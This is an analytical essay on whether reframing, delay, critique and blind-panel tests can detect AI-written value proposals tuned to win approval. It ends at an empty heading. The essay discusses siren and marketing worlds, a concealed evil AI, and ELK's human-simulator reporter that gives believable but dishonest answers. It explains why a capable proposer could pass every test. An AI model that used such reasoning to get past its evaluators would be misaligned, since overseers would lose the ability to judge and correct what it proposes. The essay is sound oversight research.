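# Can behavioral persuasion tests catch an AI that is more capable than its evaluators?

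## What is a value proposal, and why test it for persuasion?

A value proposal is a draft of all or part of a document describing how an AI company wants its models to behave. It sets out what an AI should aim for or respect, and its author offers it to other people for approval. Companies that build AI models publish these documents, which cover which requests a model should refuse, how candid it should be, and whose instructions it should follow when two people want different things. Developers train models on the documents or grade answers against them, so a change of wording can alter a product that millions of people use.

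That author may itself be an AI. In a propose-and-ratify procedure, a model called the proposer writes one or more candidate statements of values. Evaluators, who may be members of the public, company staff or weaker AI models working on their behalf, read the candidates and either approve one or send them all back. The approved text then guides later AI systems. Since one of those systems may be the next proposer, a mistake that gets past the evaluators can carry into the next round.

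This arrangement is attractive because judging a draft usually takes less work than writing one, and a capable model can consider many more cases than a committee can. The approval step also leaves the decision with people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason to keep it with them however capable models become. In mathematics, it argues, intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules, but intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs between values to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all of those choices and people would have no way to debate them.

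### Where the idea comes from

Propose-and-ratify descends from an older idea called indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that human goals are too complex to write out in full as code, which leaves the option of directing the AI to a process that would find them.

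Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). The scheme starts with a mathematical model of a human brain, places it in a specified environment where it can deliberate at length, and uses the result as the AI's goal. As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but Christiano did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

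Propose-and-ratify keeps the indirection, because nobody has to list the right values in advance, but real evaluators now do the deliberating instead of Christiano's imagined person. That person had as much time as the problem needed, while real evaluators may have only an afternoon and a text that a model wrote for them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the AI might influence even the hypothetical person, by finding a way to make them output a definition that was easy to maximize, and thought this a strong argument against the whole approach. With real evaluators, the channel of influence is much more obvious, because they read what the proposer writes.

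### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about who does the writing

Anthropic has already let models do some drafting. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and other named people wrote or drafted large parts, while Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. The acknowledgements do not identify which passages began as model drafts.

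Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on what Claude should be like and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can use that data to train future versions of Claude. So models contribute to the draft, people revise and publish it, and models then help turn it into training data for their successors. Askell and colleagues hope that a future version of the constitution might include contributions from the model being trained on it.

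Anthropic also seeks its models' agreement. It asks current Claude models for feedback on the framework, including any disagreement, and plans to add more formal channels. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic had not said who must approve changes. He suggested that the company should at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and say so publicly if it overrides either of them.

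OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. In March 2026, OpenAI had explained that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. That account does not mention models drafting the Spec. But OpenAI explained on its alignment blog that models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and scoring guides that test whether a model follows the Spec, and that at least one researcher reviewed each prompt.

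OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, as its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. It compared their views with the Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and adopted some changes where they did not. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that, with the October update, OpenAI again invited comments on the values and trade-offs. The survey resembles ratification, but OpenAI keeps the final decision. Neither company describes a full propose-and-ratify procedure. Anthropic comes closer, because models have written first drafts that fed into a document that shapes later models.

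### How a draft comes under pressure to please

Training might lead a proposer to write to please its evaluators. For most chat models, people, or models standing in for them, rate answers, and developers then adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Correct answers earn high ratings, but so can answers that sound confident or agree with what the rater already thought. A model trained this way keeps its habits when someone asks it to draft a statement of values.

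OpenAI treats this as a hazard in ordinary use. In a passage of the October Spec that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company says a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, and not to assume a preferred viewpoint merely from what it thinks someone wants to hear. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully meet the Spec.

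Pressure can also come from the way people choose among drafts, even if training has left no such habits at all. Suppose a proposer writes 100 drafts, evaluators score them, and the top score wins. Suppose too that each score is the sum of two unrelated parts, the merit of the draft and the appeal of its presentation, that both follow a bell curve, and that both vary equally from draft to draft. On average the winner will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead will come from presentation. The general rule is that presentation's share of the lead equals its share of the variance:

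share from presentation = σ_P² / (σ_M² + σ_P²)

where σ_M and σ_P are the standard deviations of merit and presentation. If presentation varies twice as much as merit, its share rises to four-fifths. The contest does raise merit, which is why people hold contests. It raises appeal at the same time, and nobody had to write a single draft with persuasion in mind. A panel that keeps rejecting drafts until one pleases it runs the same contest, only one entry at a time.

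Neither route requires the model to intend anything. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) analyzed a different problem, in which an AI that is still learning its values has a reason, based on the values it already holds, to influence which ones it learns. He worked out when this happens for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. A proposer with such a motive would be more worrying than one without, but an indifferent proposer would still have its training history, and its drafts would still compete for votes.

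### Why an approval rate cannot separate merit from persuasion

A proposal is sound if people approve it for reasons that would still hold if they fully understood its effects. A persuasion-optimized proposal has been shaped, deliberately or by selection, to win approval whether or not it deserves it. A proposal can be both, since a draft refined through a contest may also be sound, and there is nothing wrong with persuading people with good reasons or clear prose. The concern is approval that evaluators would withdraw if they understood what they had approved.

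A value proposal might include the clause "AI systems should protect people from harmful information." The proposer might introduce it with a story about a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraud. The story is presentation, and another draft could leave it out. The word "harmful" is part of the content, and its persuasive effect is harder to notice. The clause contains nothing false, but each evaluator can interpret "harmful" differently, so people who would disagree about almost any actual case can all vote yes. A rival draft that spelled out who decides what counts as harmful, and what happens to someone whose messages the system blocks by mistake, would give evaluators more to object to and might well get fewer votes.

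Suppose that 400 of 500 evaluators approve one draft because they have worked through its consequences and accept them, and 400 approve another because it seemed to state what they already believed. Both drafts score 80 percent. A panel of 5,000 would shrink the margin of error from about 3.5 percentage points to about 1, but the score would still not show why evaluators approved. Asking for their reasons helps a little, but they may repeat the reasons that the draft supplied.

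### The capability gap

How much hope a careful reader has of spotting the difference unaided depends on the capability gap, which is how much more capable the proposer is than its evaluators. The gap has three parts, and a proposer can be far ahead on one while level on another.

Knowledge is the most familiar part. OpenAI concedes that nobody can keep in mind the full range of a model's behaviors, the training process and the downstream effects, so it relies on many reviewers. If a proposer could trace more of those effects than its reviewers can, it could write a clause with drawbacks that none of them foresee. A text written for machines may also be harder for an outside panel to judge, even if it suits training very well. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution with Claude as its primary audience and put precision ahead of accessibility, while OpenAI describes the Spec's main readers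 as human.

The proposer may also be better at predicting evaluators' reactions, which is a separate skill from knowing the subject. A pollster can know little about tariffs and still know which phrase about them will persuade an audience. A proposer with this advantage can work out which wording the evaluators will approve, so it can do much of the selection among drafts before the panel meets.

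A current model can also write a proposal as long as the 84-page *Claude's Constitution* in minutes, while a diligent person might take a day to read it. This speed lets more drafts compete, which raises the top score. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of 10 drafts scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. No human panel will read 1,000 constitutions, so AI evaluators would probably judge the early rounds, and their weaknesses would help decide which drafts people see.

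Anthropic's authors expect the gap to matter eventually: they describe their project as creating entities whose capabilities "may come to rival or exceed our own". Evaluators in that position could not rely on seeing through a draft by reading it. They could still change the conditions under which people judge the draft and watch whether the approval survives. A behavioral test does this, using only the proposal and people's responses to it and never looking inside the model. There are four:

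- **Reframing:** state the same values in different words and see whether people still approve.
- **Delay:** ask again after some time has passed.
- **Critique:** put the case against the proposal to the evaluators before they decide.
- **Blind panels:** have people judge the proposal without knowing where it came from.

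## What does each test look for, and how much does a pass tell us?

Suppose a proposer offers the clause "Act on what each person would want after a year of reflection guided by the assistant." It sounds generous because people often want things they later regret, and the clause puts their considered wishes ahead of their impulses. It also allows for differences between people, because a monk and a stockbroker would each get what they had come to want.

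The flaw is in the last four words, because whoever guides a year of reflection chooses which questions to raise first, which facts to mention and which of a person's conflicting wishes to dwell on. For example, a nurse might be torn between a promotion and moving home to be near her father. One guide might spend the spring on her ambitions and another on her childhood. Neither would need to tell her anything false, yet what she sincerely wanted by December could depend on which guide she had. The assistant would then act on wishes it had helped to form. A company that controlled the assistant could shift what millions of people want and still comply with the clause. If most evaluators would withdraw their approval on seeing this, the proposal is unsound.

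Each of the four tests looks for a symptom of manipulation, because manipulation itself would be hard to measure directly. Experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that in many cases there may be no clear line between the two, such as when someone selects facts to support a case. The symptom each test looks for depends on where its designers think persuasion occurs.

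### Reframing

In a reframing test, the organizers have someone rewrite the proposal with different words and examples but the same values. One group of evaluators votes on the original and another votes on the rewrite. The organizers then compare the two approval rates. If 80 percent approve the original and only 55 percent approve the rewrite, much of the original's support probably came from its wording. With 500 people in each group, a difference of up to about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

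Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), call the underlying principle invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. People often violate it. In one study they describe, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and recovery, while others read the equivalent statistic that 10 of 100 die. In the survival version, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent in the mortality version. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students who knew statistics than among clinic patients, so a panel of experts would need this test as much as anyone.

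Tversky and Kahneman also found that people respect invariance when they can easily see that it applies. Someone who reads both versions side by side may give the same answer twice just to be consistent, so the organizers need a separate group for each version.

The LessWrong post *truthseeking processes tend to be frame invariant* applies the same principle. What is true about something generally doesn't depend on how a person frames it, so a judgment that changes with the framing may come from a habit of thought that is poorly suited to finding the truth. But a judgment that stays the same through every rewording may still be wrong.

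Checking that two statements of values match is harder than checking the cancer figures, where anyone can see that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. The organizers could apply that standard by asking a third group whether the two texts mean the same thing.

A fair rewrite of the guided-reflection clause might read, "Help people get what they would choose if the assistant had helped them think it over for a year." The wording is plainer, but it would probably win about as many votes because people like the idea, which has not changed. A harsher version, such as "The assistant may spend a year influencing what you want, and then act on the result," would probably do worse. But the proposal's defenders would complain that "influencing" adds an accusation,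 and organizers who wanted a neutral rewrite would be inclined to agree and reject that version. They would insist on keeping it only if they had already noticed the flaw.

### Delay

The delay test resembles the cooling-off period for door-to-door sales. In the United States, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, gives people until midnight of the third business day to cancel certain purchases made at home or at a seller's temporary location, without giving a reason. The FTC says the rule, which dates from 1972, protects people in places where they are especially vulnerable to high-pressure selling. The delay lets buyers reconsider after the salesperson has gone.

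In the test, evaluators vote, wait a week or a month without further contact with the proposer, and vote again. The organizers measure how far approval falls. They assume that persuasion depends on a temporary state of mind, such as fear, hurry or excitement after a good speech. Salespeople can create that state deliberately. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations with AI models, includes "false urgency" among its 15 manipulation strategies and defines it as pressure that deprives the user of time to reflect and cross-check. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a political example in which officials frighten the public through a compliant media and then push through a security bill that strengthens their own hold on power. A second vote might go differently once people were calmer.

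For the second vote, organizers have to ask every evaluator again. Under the FTC's rule, a buyer who does nothing keeps the purchase. If organizers likewise only let evaluators withdraw their approval, they would count everyone who was busy or had forgotten as still in favor. They also need a fresh group that reads the proposal for the first time on the later date, because news in the meantime can change opinions. Approval can also fall because people have forgotten the argument, even if it was a good one.

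A month's wait probably wouldn't change the evaluators' minds much about the guided-reflection clause. They approved it because they liked the idea of people thinking things over, not because anyone had hurried or frightened them. A month of thinking it over might even strengthen their support.

### Critique

In a critique test, some evaluators read the case against a proposal before they vote, others see only the proposal, and the organizers compare the two groups' approval rates. A much lower rate among those who read the critique suggests that the others approved because nobody had told them about a drawback. The designers assume that a draft persuades by leaving out counterarguments, so the test is well suited to catching persuasion by omission, where every sentence may be true.

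The critic can be a person or another AI model. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) describes training "critic-AIs" to tell people when another AI is manipulating them. The models then debate the accusation until people can see which is right. Davidson expects this to work where people can judge the debate with confidence, but expects judging to become very difficult once very advanced models are arguing about unfamiliar technologies.

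The fall in votes may also reflect the critic's skill. A critic who presents only the case against a proposal is persuading too, and a skilled one could turn many voters against a sound proposal. Letting the proposer reply would help, but it would also give the proposer another chance to persuade. Organizers could instead compare the fall with the effect of similarly long critiques on other proposals.

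Critique is the most likely of the four tests to catch the flaw in the guided-reflection clause, because a critic can state the flaw in one sentence. But critics might well begin with more obvious objections, such as that a year is too long to wait for help with a dinner menu, or that a four-year-old cannot usefully reflect for a year. The proposer could respond by shortening the period for small decisions and giving parents a role. The clause would then look more careful but would still include the guide.

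If a critic did ask who watches the guide, the proposer could add that guidance "must be balanced and honest", and many evaluators would accept that. They can picture a biased guide more easily than a polite, truthful one that changes what they want, although the nurse's two guides were both truthful.

### Blind panels

Courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses. In the United States, each side chooses and pays its own, and Robertson (2010) argues in *Blind Expertise* that this makes experts look like hired guns and too often leads judges and juries to the wrong conclusion. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes a remedy in which a neutral intermediary chooses an expert, who reviews the case before learning which side requested the review.

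A blind panel for value proposals tests how much a proposal's presentation affects its approval. Panel members read only the clause, without knowing who wrote it or seeing the proposer's case for it, including any introduction, stories or answers to questions. A comparison group reads the clause with its full presentation, and the organizers subtract the blind panel's approval rate from the comparison group's. If 80 percent approve with the presentation and 60 percent approve without it, the presentation raised approval by 20 percentage points.

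Researchers who study AI persuasion use nearly the same measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had UK adults discuss political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between those people and a control group that had no such conversation.

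What the control group sees affects the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group cards that also favored one side. The comparison therefore shows how much more effect a conversation with an AI has than one-sided reading material. Similarly, if a "blind" panel had read a summary of the proposer's arguments, the pitch would look weaker than it was.

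The designers of a blind panel assume that persuasion comes from exposure to the pitch. That assumption suits a courtroom better than a value proposal. An expert witness can examine an X-ray or a skid mark, which neither side's lawyers created, but the panel has to examine the proposer's own text. Blinding can't remove that text because it is what the panel is judging. The guided-reflection clause is a single sentence that appeals to people without a pitch. Panel members would like it for the same reasons as everyone else, so the difference between the groups would be close to zero.

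### When the appeal lies in the content

So the clause could pass all four tests without any trick to defeat them. People approve of it because of the idea it contains, and rewriting the clause, waiting a month or removing the pitch leaves that idea in place. A critic could attack the idea, but only after seeing what was wrong with it.

Gorin's paper helps explain why. It examines the common view that manipulation always bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, and several of its cases match a test. In one, a doctor steers a patient away from a treatment by telling her that 10 percent of patients die. She would have accepted the treatment if she had heard that 90 percent survive, so reframing the statistic would expose the doctor. In another, a candidate who doubts the truth of Scripture quotes it to win over religious voters. The quotations couldn't sway a blind panel that read only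 the candidate's policies.

Gorin then describes James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects, accepts them and takes his own life. James does not frighten him or exploit a quirk of wording, and Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons or sound arguments. Whether or not we call this manipulation, a rewrite would not have helped Jacques, and he had already taken time to reflect. Someone might have saved him by arguing that life can have meaning without God, which is the kind of help that a critique test is meant to provide.

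### The likelihood ratio

Passing a test can still be good evidence even if some bad proposals also pass. How good depends on a comparison between two pass rates:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | persuasion-optimized)

P(pass | sound) is the probability that a sound proposal passes. In these calculations, "persuasion-optimized" covers only unsound proposals. If sound proposals pass three times as often as persuasion-optimized ones, the ratio is 3. If both kinds pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that a proposal is sound, however difficult the test looked.

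Doctors use the same quantity. In *Diagnostic tests 4*, Deeks and Altman (2004) give an example about obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 28.4 percent had smoked at least 40 "pack years" (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking), compared with 1.4 percent of 144 patients without it. The ratio is about 20, and Deeks and Altman say that a ratio above 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

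To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds that held before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A patient with a 10 percent chance of the disease has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of a little over 2 to 1, or about a 70 percent chance. With several tests, we multiply by each ratio in turn if the tests are independent, meaning that among proposals of the same kind, passing one test does not make a proposal any more likely to pass the next.

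Davidson makes a related distinction between symmetric persuasion techniques, which work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. If a proposer relies on a symmetric technique that a test cannot detect, the proposer's sound and unsound drafts will pass at similar rates, so the ratio of those rates will be close to 1.

### Three cases

The pass rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Each case assumes that, before any testing, the proposal is as likely to be sound as persuasion-optimized.

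**Case (a): crude persuasion and independent tests.** Sound proposals pass each test 90 percent of the time and crudely persuasive ones pass 30 percent of the time, so each pass has a ratio of 3. Four independent passes give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds are 81 to 1 and the chance that the proposal is sound is about 99 percent. Of every 10,000 sound proposals, 6,561 would pass all four tests, compared with 81 of every 10,000 crude ones. About a third of the sound proposals would fail at least one test.

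**In case (b), all four tests share one blind spot.** The pass rates are the same as in case (a), but perhaps every group of evaluators assumes that a truthful guide cannot steer anyone. Any proposal that passes one test then passes the other three, so the extra passes add no evidence and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An organizer who treated the tests as independent would report 99 percent from the same results. Real tests probably fall between the two cases, depending on how often critics and panels make the same mistakes.

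**Case (c): refined persuasion.** The tests are independent again, but persuasion-optimized proposals now pass each one 85 percent of the time, as they might if the proposer could foresee the evaluators' objections. The ratio for each pass is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Four passes give odds of about 1.26 to 1, or a probability of 56 percent, which is only slightly above the 50 percent the organizers started with.

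| Case | Sound proposals pass each test | Persuasion-optimized proposals pass each test | Odds multiplied by, after four passes | Chance of being sound, starting from 50% | Chance of being sound, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Crude persuasion, independent tests | 90% | 30% | 81 | 99% | 90% |
| (b) One shared blind spot | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| (c) Refined persuasion, independent tests | 90% | 85% | 1.26 | 56% | 12% |

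The last column matters if sound proposals are rare. If only one draft in ten is sound before testing, a draft approved after four passes in case (c) has an 88 percent chance of being unsound.

More tests of the same quality would not solve the problem in case (c). To reach the 81 to 1 of case (a), the organizers would need a proposal to pass 77 independent tests, and only about 3 in 10,000 sound proposals would pass them all. A better test, one that refined persuasion passes much less often, would help far more than dozens of weak ones.

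Crude and refined persuasion may also occur together. Suppose that nine in ten persuasion-optimized proposals are crude, as in case (a), and one in ten is refined, as in case (c). Starting again from even odds, four independent passes make a proposal about 92 percent likely to be sound. The tests would remove 94 percent of the unsound proposals, including most of the crude ones, but would let through about half of the refined ones. As a result, nearly nine in ten of the unsound proposals that pass would be refined.

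### Where would the pass rates come from?

Deeks and Altman could calculate a ratio because they knew which patients had airway disease. Evaluators of value proposals have no comparable diagnosis. Davidson's plan for training AIs to detect manipulation begins with statements whose truth people already know. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked whether the plan would work for philosophy. People lack both a reliable list of true and false philosophical statements and a clear idea of which philosophical arguments count as manipulation, and the same is true for values.

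The organizers could write some deliberately flawed proposals, mix them in with the rest and count how many pass. This would be worth doing, because it would replace the invented 30 percent with a measured figure. But the figure would be based on the kinds of flaw the organizers know how to write. It would be a much weaker guide to proposals from a model that can think of other flaws, and the difference between 30 and 85 percent matters most for those proposals.

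### What the tests do catch

Crude persuasion is common enough to be worth catching. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in what Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote to people about public policy. The cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one. When they instead gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 percent still did. A proposer could also use such cues without anyone telling it to.

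The four tests are reasonably well matched to those habits. Delay gives fear and false urgency time to wear off. A critic can point out a false promise, and members of a blind panel cannot feel pressure from a pitch they never see. Reframing removes loaded words. When the persuasion is crude, a failed test is also strong evidence, enough to justify sending a draft back. In case (a), sound proposals fail 10 percent of the time and crude ones fail 70 percent, so a single failure lowers even odds that a proposal is sound to 1 to 7, or about 13 percent.

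Crude methods may not be the most persuasive, however. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model told to manipulate people used manipulative cues far more often than one that was not, but the outcomes often did not differ significantly. People changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, although this was only a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

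The methods that made those models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a critic with time to check the facts would have had errors to find. The guided-reflection clause, however, makes no factual claim to check, and it contains none of the eight cues.

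## Why might a more capable proposer pass every test?

The guided-reflection clause shows that an unsound proposal can get through all four tests. It is only one invented example, though, and an organizer might hope that such clauses are too rare to matter. The argument that a capable proposer would turn them up anyway has four premises:

1. An inspection is simpler than the thing it inspects.
2. Some bad proposals therefore satisfy the whole inspection.
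3. A strong enough search for proposals that pass will find some of these bad ones.
4. Adding a test only adds a condition to the search.

"Search" here means any process that selects drafts by how well they will do with evaluators, such as a contest between drafts, a round of training, or a model predicting how readers will respond before it writes. If all four premises hold, a proposer above some level of capability can meet any conditions the evaluators set with a proposal that may still be unsound.

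### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Most of this argument comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), which is about choosing whole future worlds. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is actively evil and has concealed it. People allow the AI only to design possible futures, each with a plan for bringing it about, and they inspect the designs and choose. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to offer. It would therefore design a siren world, which looks irresistible and conceals something terrible.

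Armstrong imagines falling for a siren world that looks complicated, wrong and even frightening at first, with a hint of something more behind it. As he investigates, he finds patterns that seem to explain his own values, including some he had never put into words. Each doubt leads him to a new reason to approve. Meanwhile, the AI hides the world's suffering in details too complex for him to follow. A month's delay would probably make him more certain, and a critic would raise doubts he believed he had already settled.

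Armstrong's term "inspection criteria" covers everything the inspectors use, including their values, their measurements, the way they follow up a first impression, and any clever plan for finding out what is really going on. Even combined, these are far simpler than a universe, so a universe could contain a great deal of harm that they miss. He makes an exception for perfect criteria, but anyone who had those would already have solved the problem of specifying good values and would hardly need the AI's designs.

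Armstrong then drops the assumption that someone designs the world to deceive. A siren world is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible worlds will eventually reach one. Siren worlds may be rare, because they need both misery and a way to hide it. But if the search ranks worlds by how much they impress the inspectors, the winner will probably be what Armstrong calls a marketing world, selected for its appeal with no deceiver behind it. It need not hide any evil, but it may still be a terrible place, because the search selected it only for seeming good.

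Armstrong illustrates why good worlds tend to lose this contest by imagining two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale that both of them know. One has a population of people who are happy in their own right, and it doesn't control them much. The other has puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything, and an outside observer can't tell that they are puppets. The puppets should score higher, because real people have bad days and don't make a point of showing their happiness on good ones.

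A value proposal is much shorter than a description of a world, but its effects can be just as hard to inspect. Unlike a siren proposal, a marketing proposal doesn't require a proposer that wants to deceive its evaluators. It can result from a process that keeps whatever pleases them, such as the contest among 100 drafts described earlier.

Inspecting in stages does not avoid the problem. Armstrong considers a search that filters worlds by a summary score, then a deeper automated check, then a brief look by a person. He says this search selects for worlds that "pass the summary, pass automated checking, seduce the inspector". The three filters together form a single target. If a proposer's drafts have to survive rewording, delay, critique and a blind panel, those four conditions also form a single target.

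### Why not ask the proposer?

A commenter on Armstrong's post wondered why someone who trusts an AI to show them good futures wouldn't just ask it to explain what is good. Evaluators might likewise ask a proposer whether they would regret approving its draft. A model that can predict how evaluators will react to a clause may also have some idea of what the clause would do.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond to explain why the answer might be worthless. An AI that operates the vault's machinery predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose footage people would rate most highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might stop a thief, and another might replace the diamond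 with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

The prediction model must contain information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage. So the researchers consider training a "reporter" to use the model's internal information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the right answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the prediction model's information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

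An honest model and a human simulator, which answers as a person would, give the same answers wherever people can check, so the training data doesn't favor the honest one. They differ only when a person would be fooled. If the people who supply the training answers make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

The same ambiguity would affect a question about the guided-reflection clause. Evaluators might ask whether people would still approve of the clause if they fully understood it. A proposer that reported its own knowledge might answer no, while one that had learned to give answers its evaluators found believable would answer yes. Evaluators who had not noticed the problem with the guide could not tell which kind of proposer they had.

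Christiano and colleagues also discuss adding more cameras and sensors, which is roughly equivalent to an organizer adding more behavioral tests. They think it wise to have many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also dislike the idea of having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to be guarding it. The vault is also the easier case, because whether a diamond is on its pedestal is a plain matter of fact. It is much harder to settle whether people would endorse a clause if they fully understood it.

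### What later work changed

ARC later ran a prize for proposed solutions. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the prediction model's internal state, because a reporter that only simulated a viewer might give the same answer every time the footage looked the same. ARC found a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that the footage allows. Its answers would then vary more without being any more honest. The fourth premise describes this sequence, in which researchers added a condition and a dishonest reporter could still meet it.

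The Alignment Research Center's later research moved from the reporter's answers to the workings of the prediction model. Footage normally shows a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, but after tampering, something else produces the reassuring footage. If people could always tell such mechanisms apart by examining the model's internals, they could reject plans that relied on tampering. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* offers a guess of about 20 percent for the chance that people can always do this, in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. It also offers no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart, and suggests that even in fairly pessimistic cases the problem might stay manageable for a long time, potentially up to fairly superhuman systems.

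This work changed where ARC looked for a solution, but it did not give evaluators a way to distinguish the two reporters by their answers alone. A behavioral test uses only a model's outputs, not its internals, so it could not use ARC's newer approach even if the 20 percent guess proved right.

The closest thing ARC had to a counterexample was the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, pick a random smaller number *a*, multiply *a* by itself until you have *n* copies, and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes:

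aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a try or two. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every possible *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who tried all 560 possible values of *a* would wrongly conclude that 561 is prime.

### Sound proposals may be more numerous or easier to write

Armstrong grants that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, because it is often easier to be honest than to keep up a pretense. A commenter on his post went further and suggested that the things people value in a society are connected, so a world that did very well on the values we remembered to list would probably do well on the others. Similarly, if you asked for a fast, efficient and durable car but forgot to mention aerodynamics, you still wouldn't get one shaped like a brick, because it would be slow and use too much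 fuel. By the same reasoning, writing a sound proposal might be the easiest way to pass four demanding tests.

A commenter suggested that a world with a low abortion rate would also tend to have less poverty and sexism. Armstrong replied that a world can score high on two values, but the world that scores highest on one need not score high on the other. He said a search for the lowest possible abortion rate would lead to a world with no conceptions, or perhaps no people.

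The car example also depends on somebody driving the car. A speed test rules out a brick because the brick would have to move. The four behavioral tests measure only how people react to a text before anyone has put it into effect, so people can approve a clause that wouldn't work.

An unsound proposal also doesn't always need extra machinery to hide its flaw. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with slightly wrong values might create a world that looked as good as a siren world, and that slightly wrong AIs are more likely than perfect ones. The guided-reflection clause is slightly wrong in this way. Its flaw is visible, and a well-meaning author could have written it.

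Even if a large majority of the proposals that pass are sound, most of those that also meet an extra requirement can be unsound. Between 2 and 10,000, exactly 1,236 numbers pass the Fermat test for every *a*, and 1,229 of them are prime. A random pick from the 1,236 therefore has a better than 99 percent chance of being prime. But if the number must also be greater than 5 and end in 5, it will be divisible by 5 and so not prime. Two such numbers, 1,105 and 2,465, pass the test, so a search for one will succeed but can only find a false pass.

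For value proposals, the extra requirement might be exceptionally high approval. Suppose the organizers want 95 percent approval from a public that disagrees about how much an AI should protect people from themselves. A proposal that spelled out its trade-offs might never reach that level, while a vague one, such as the earlier clause about "harmful information", might reach it easily. The objection is therefore strongest when organizers accept any draft that meets a modest approval threshold, and it weakens as they demand more approval than a candid proposal could win.

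### Real searches are limited

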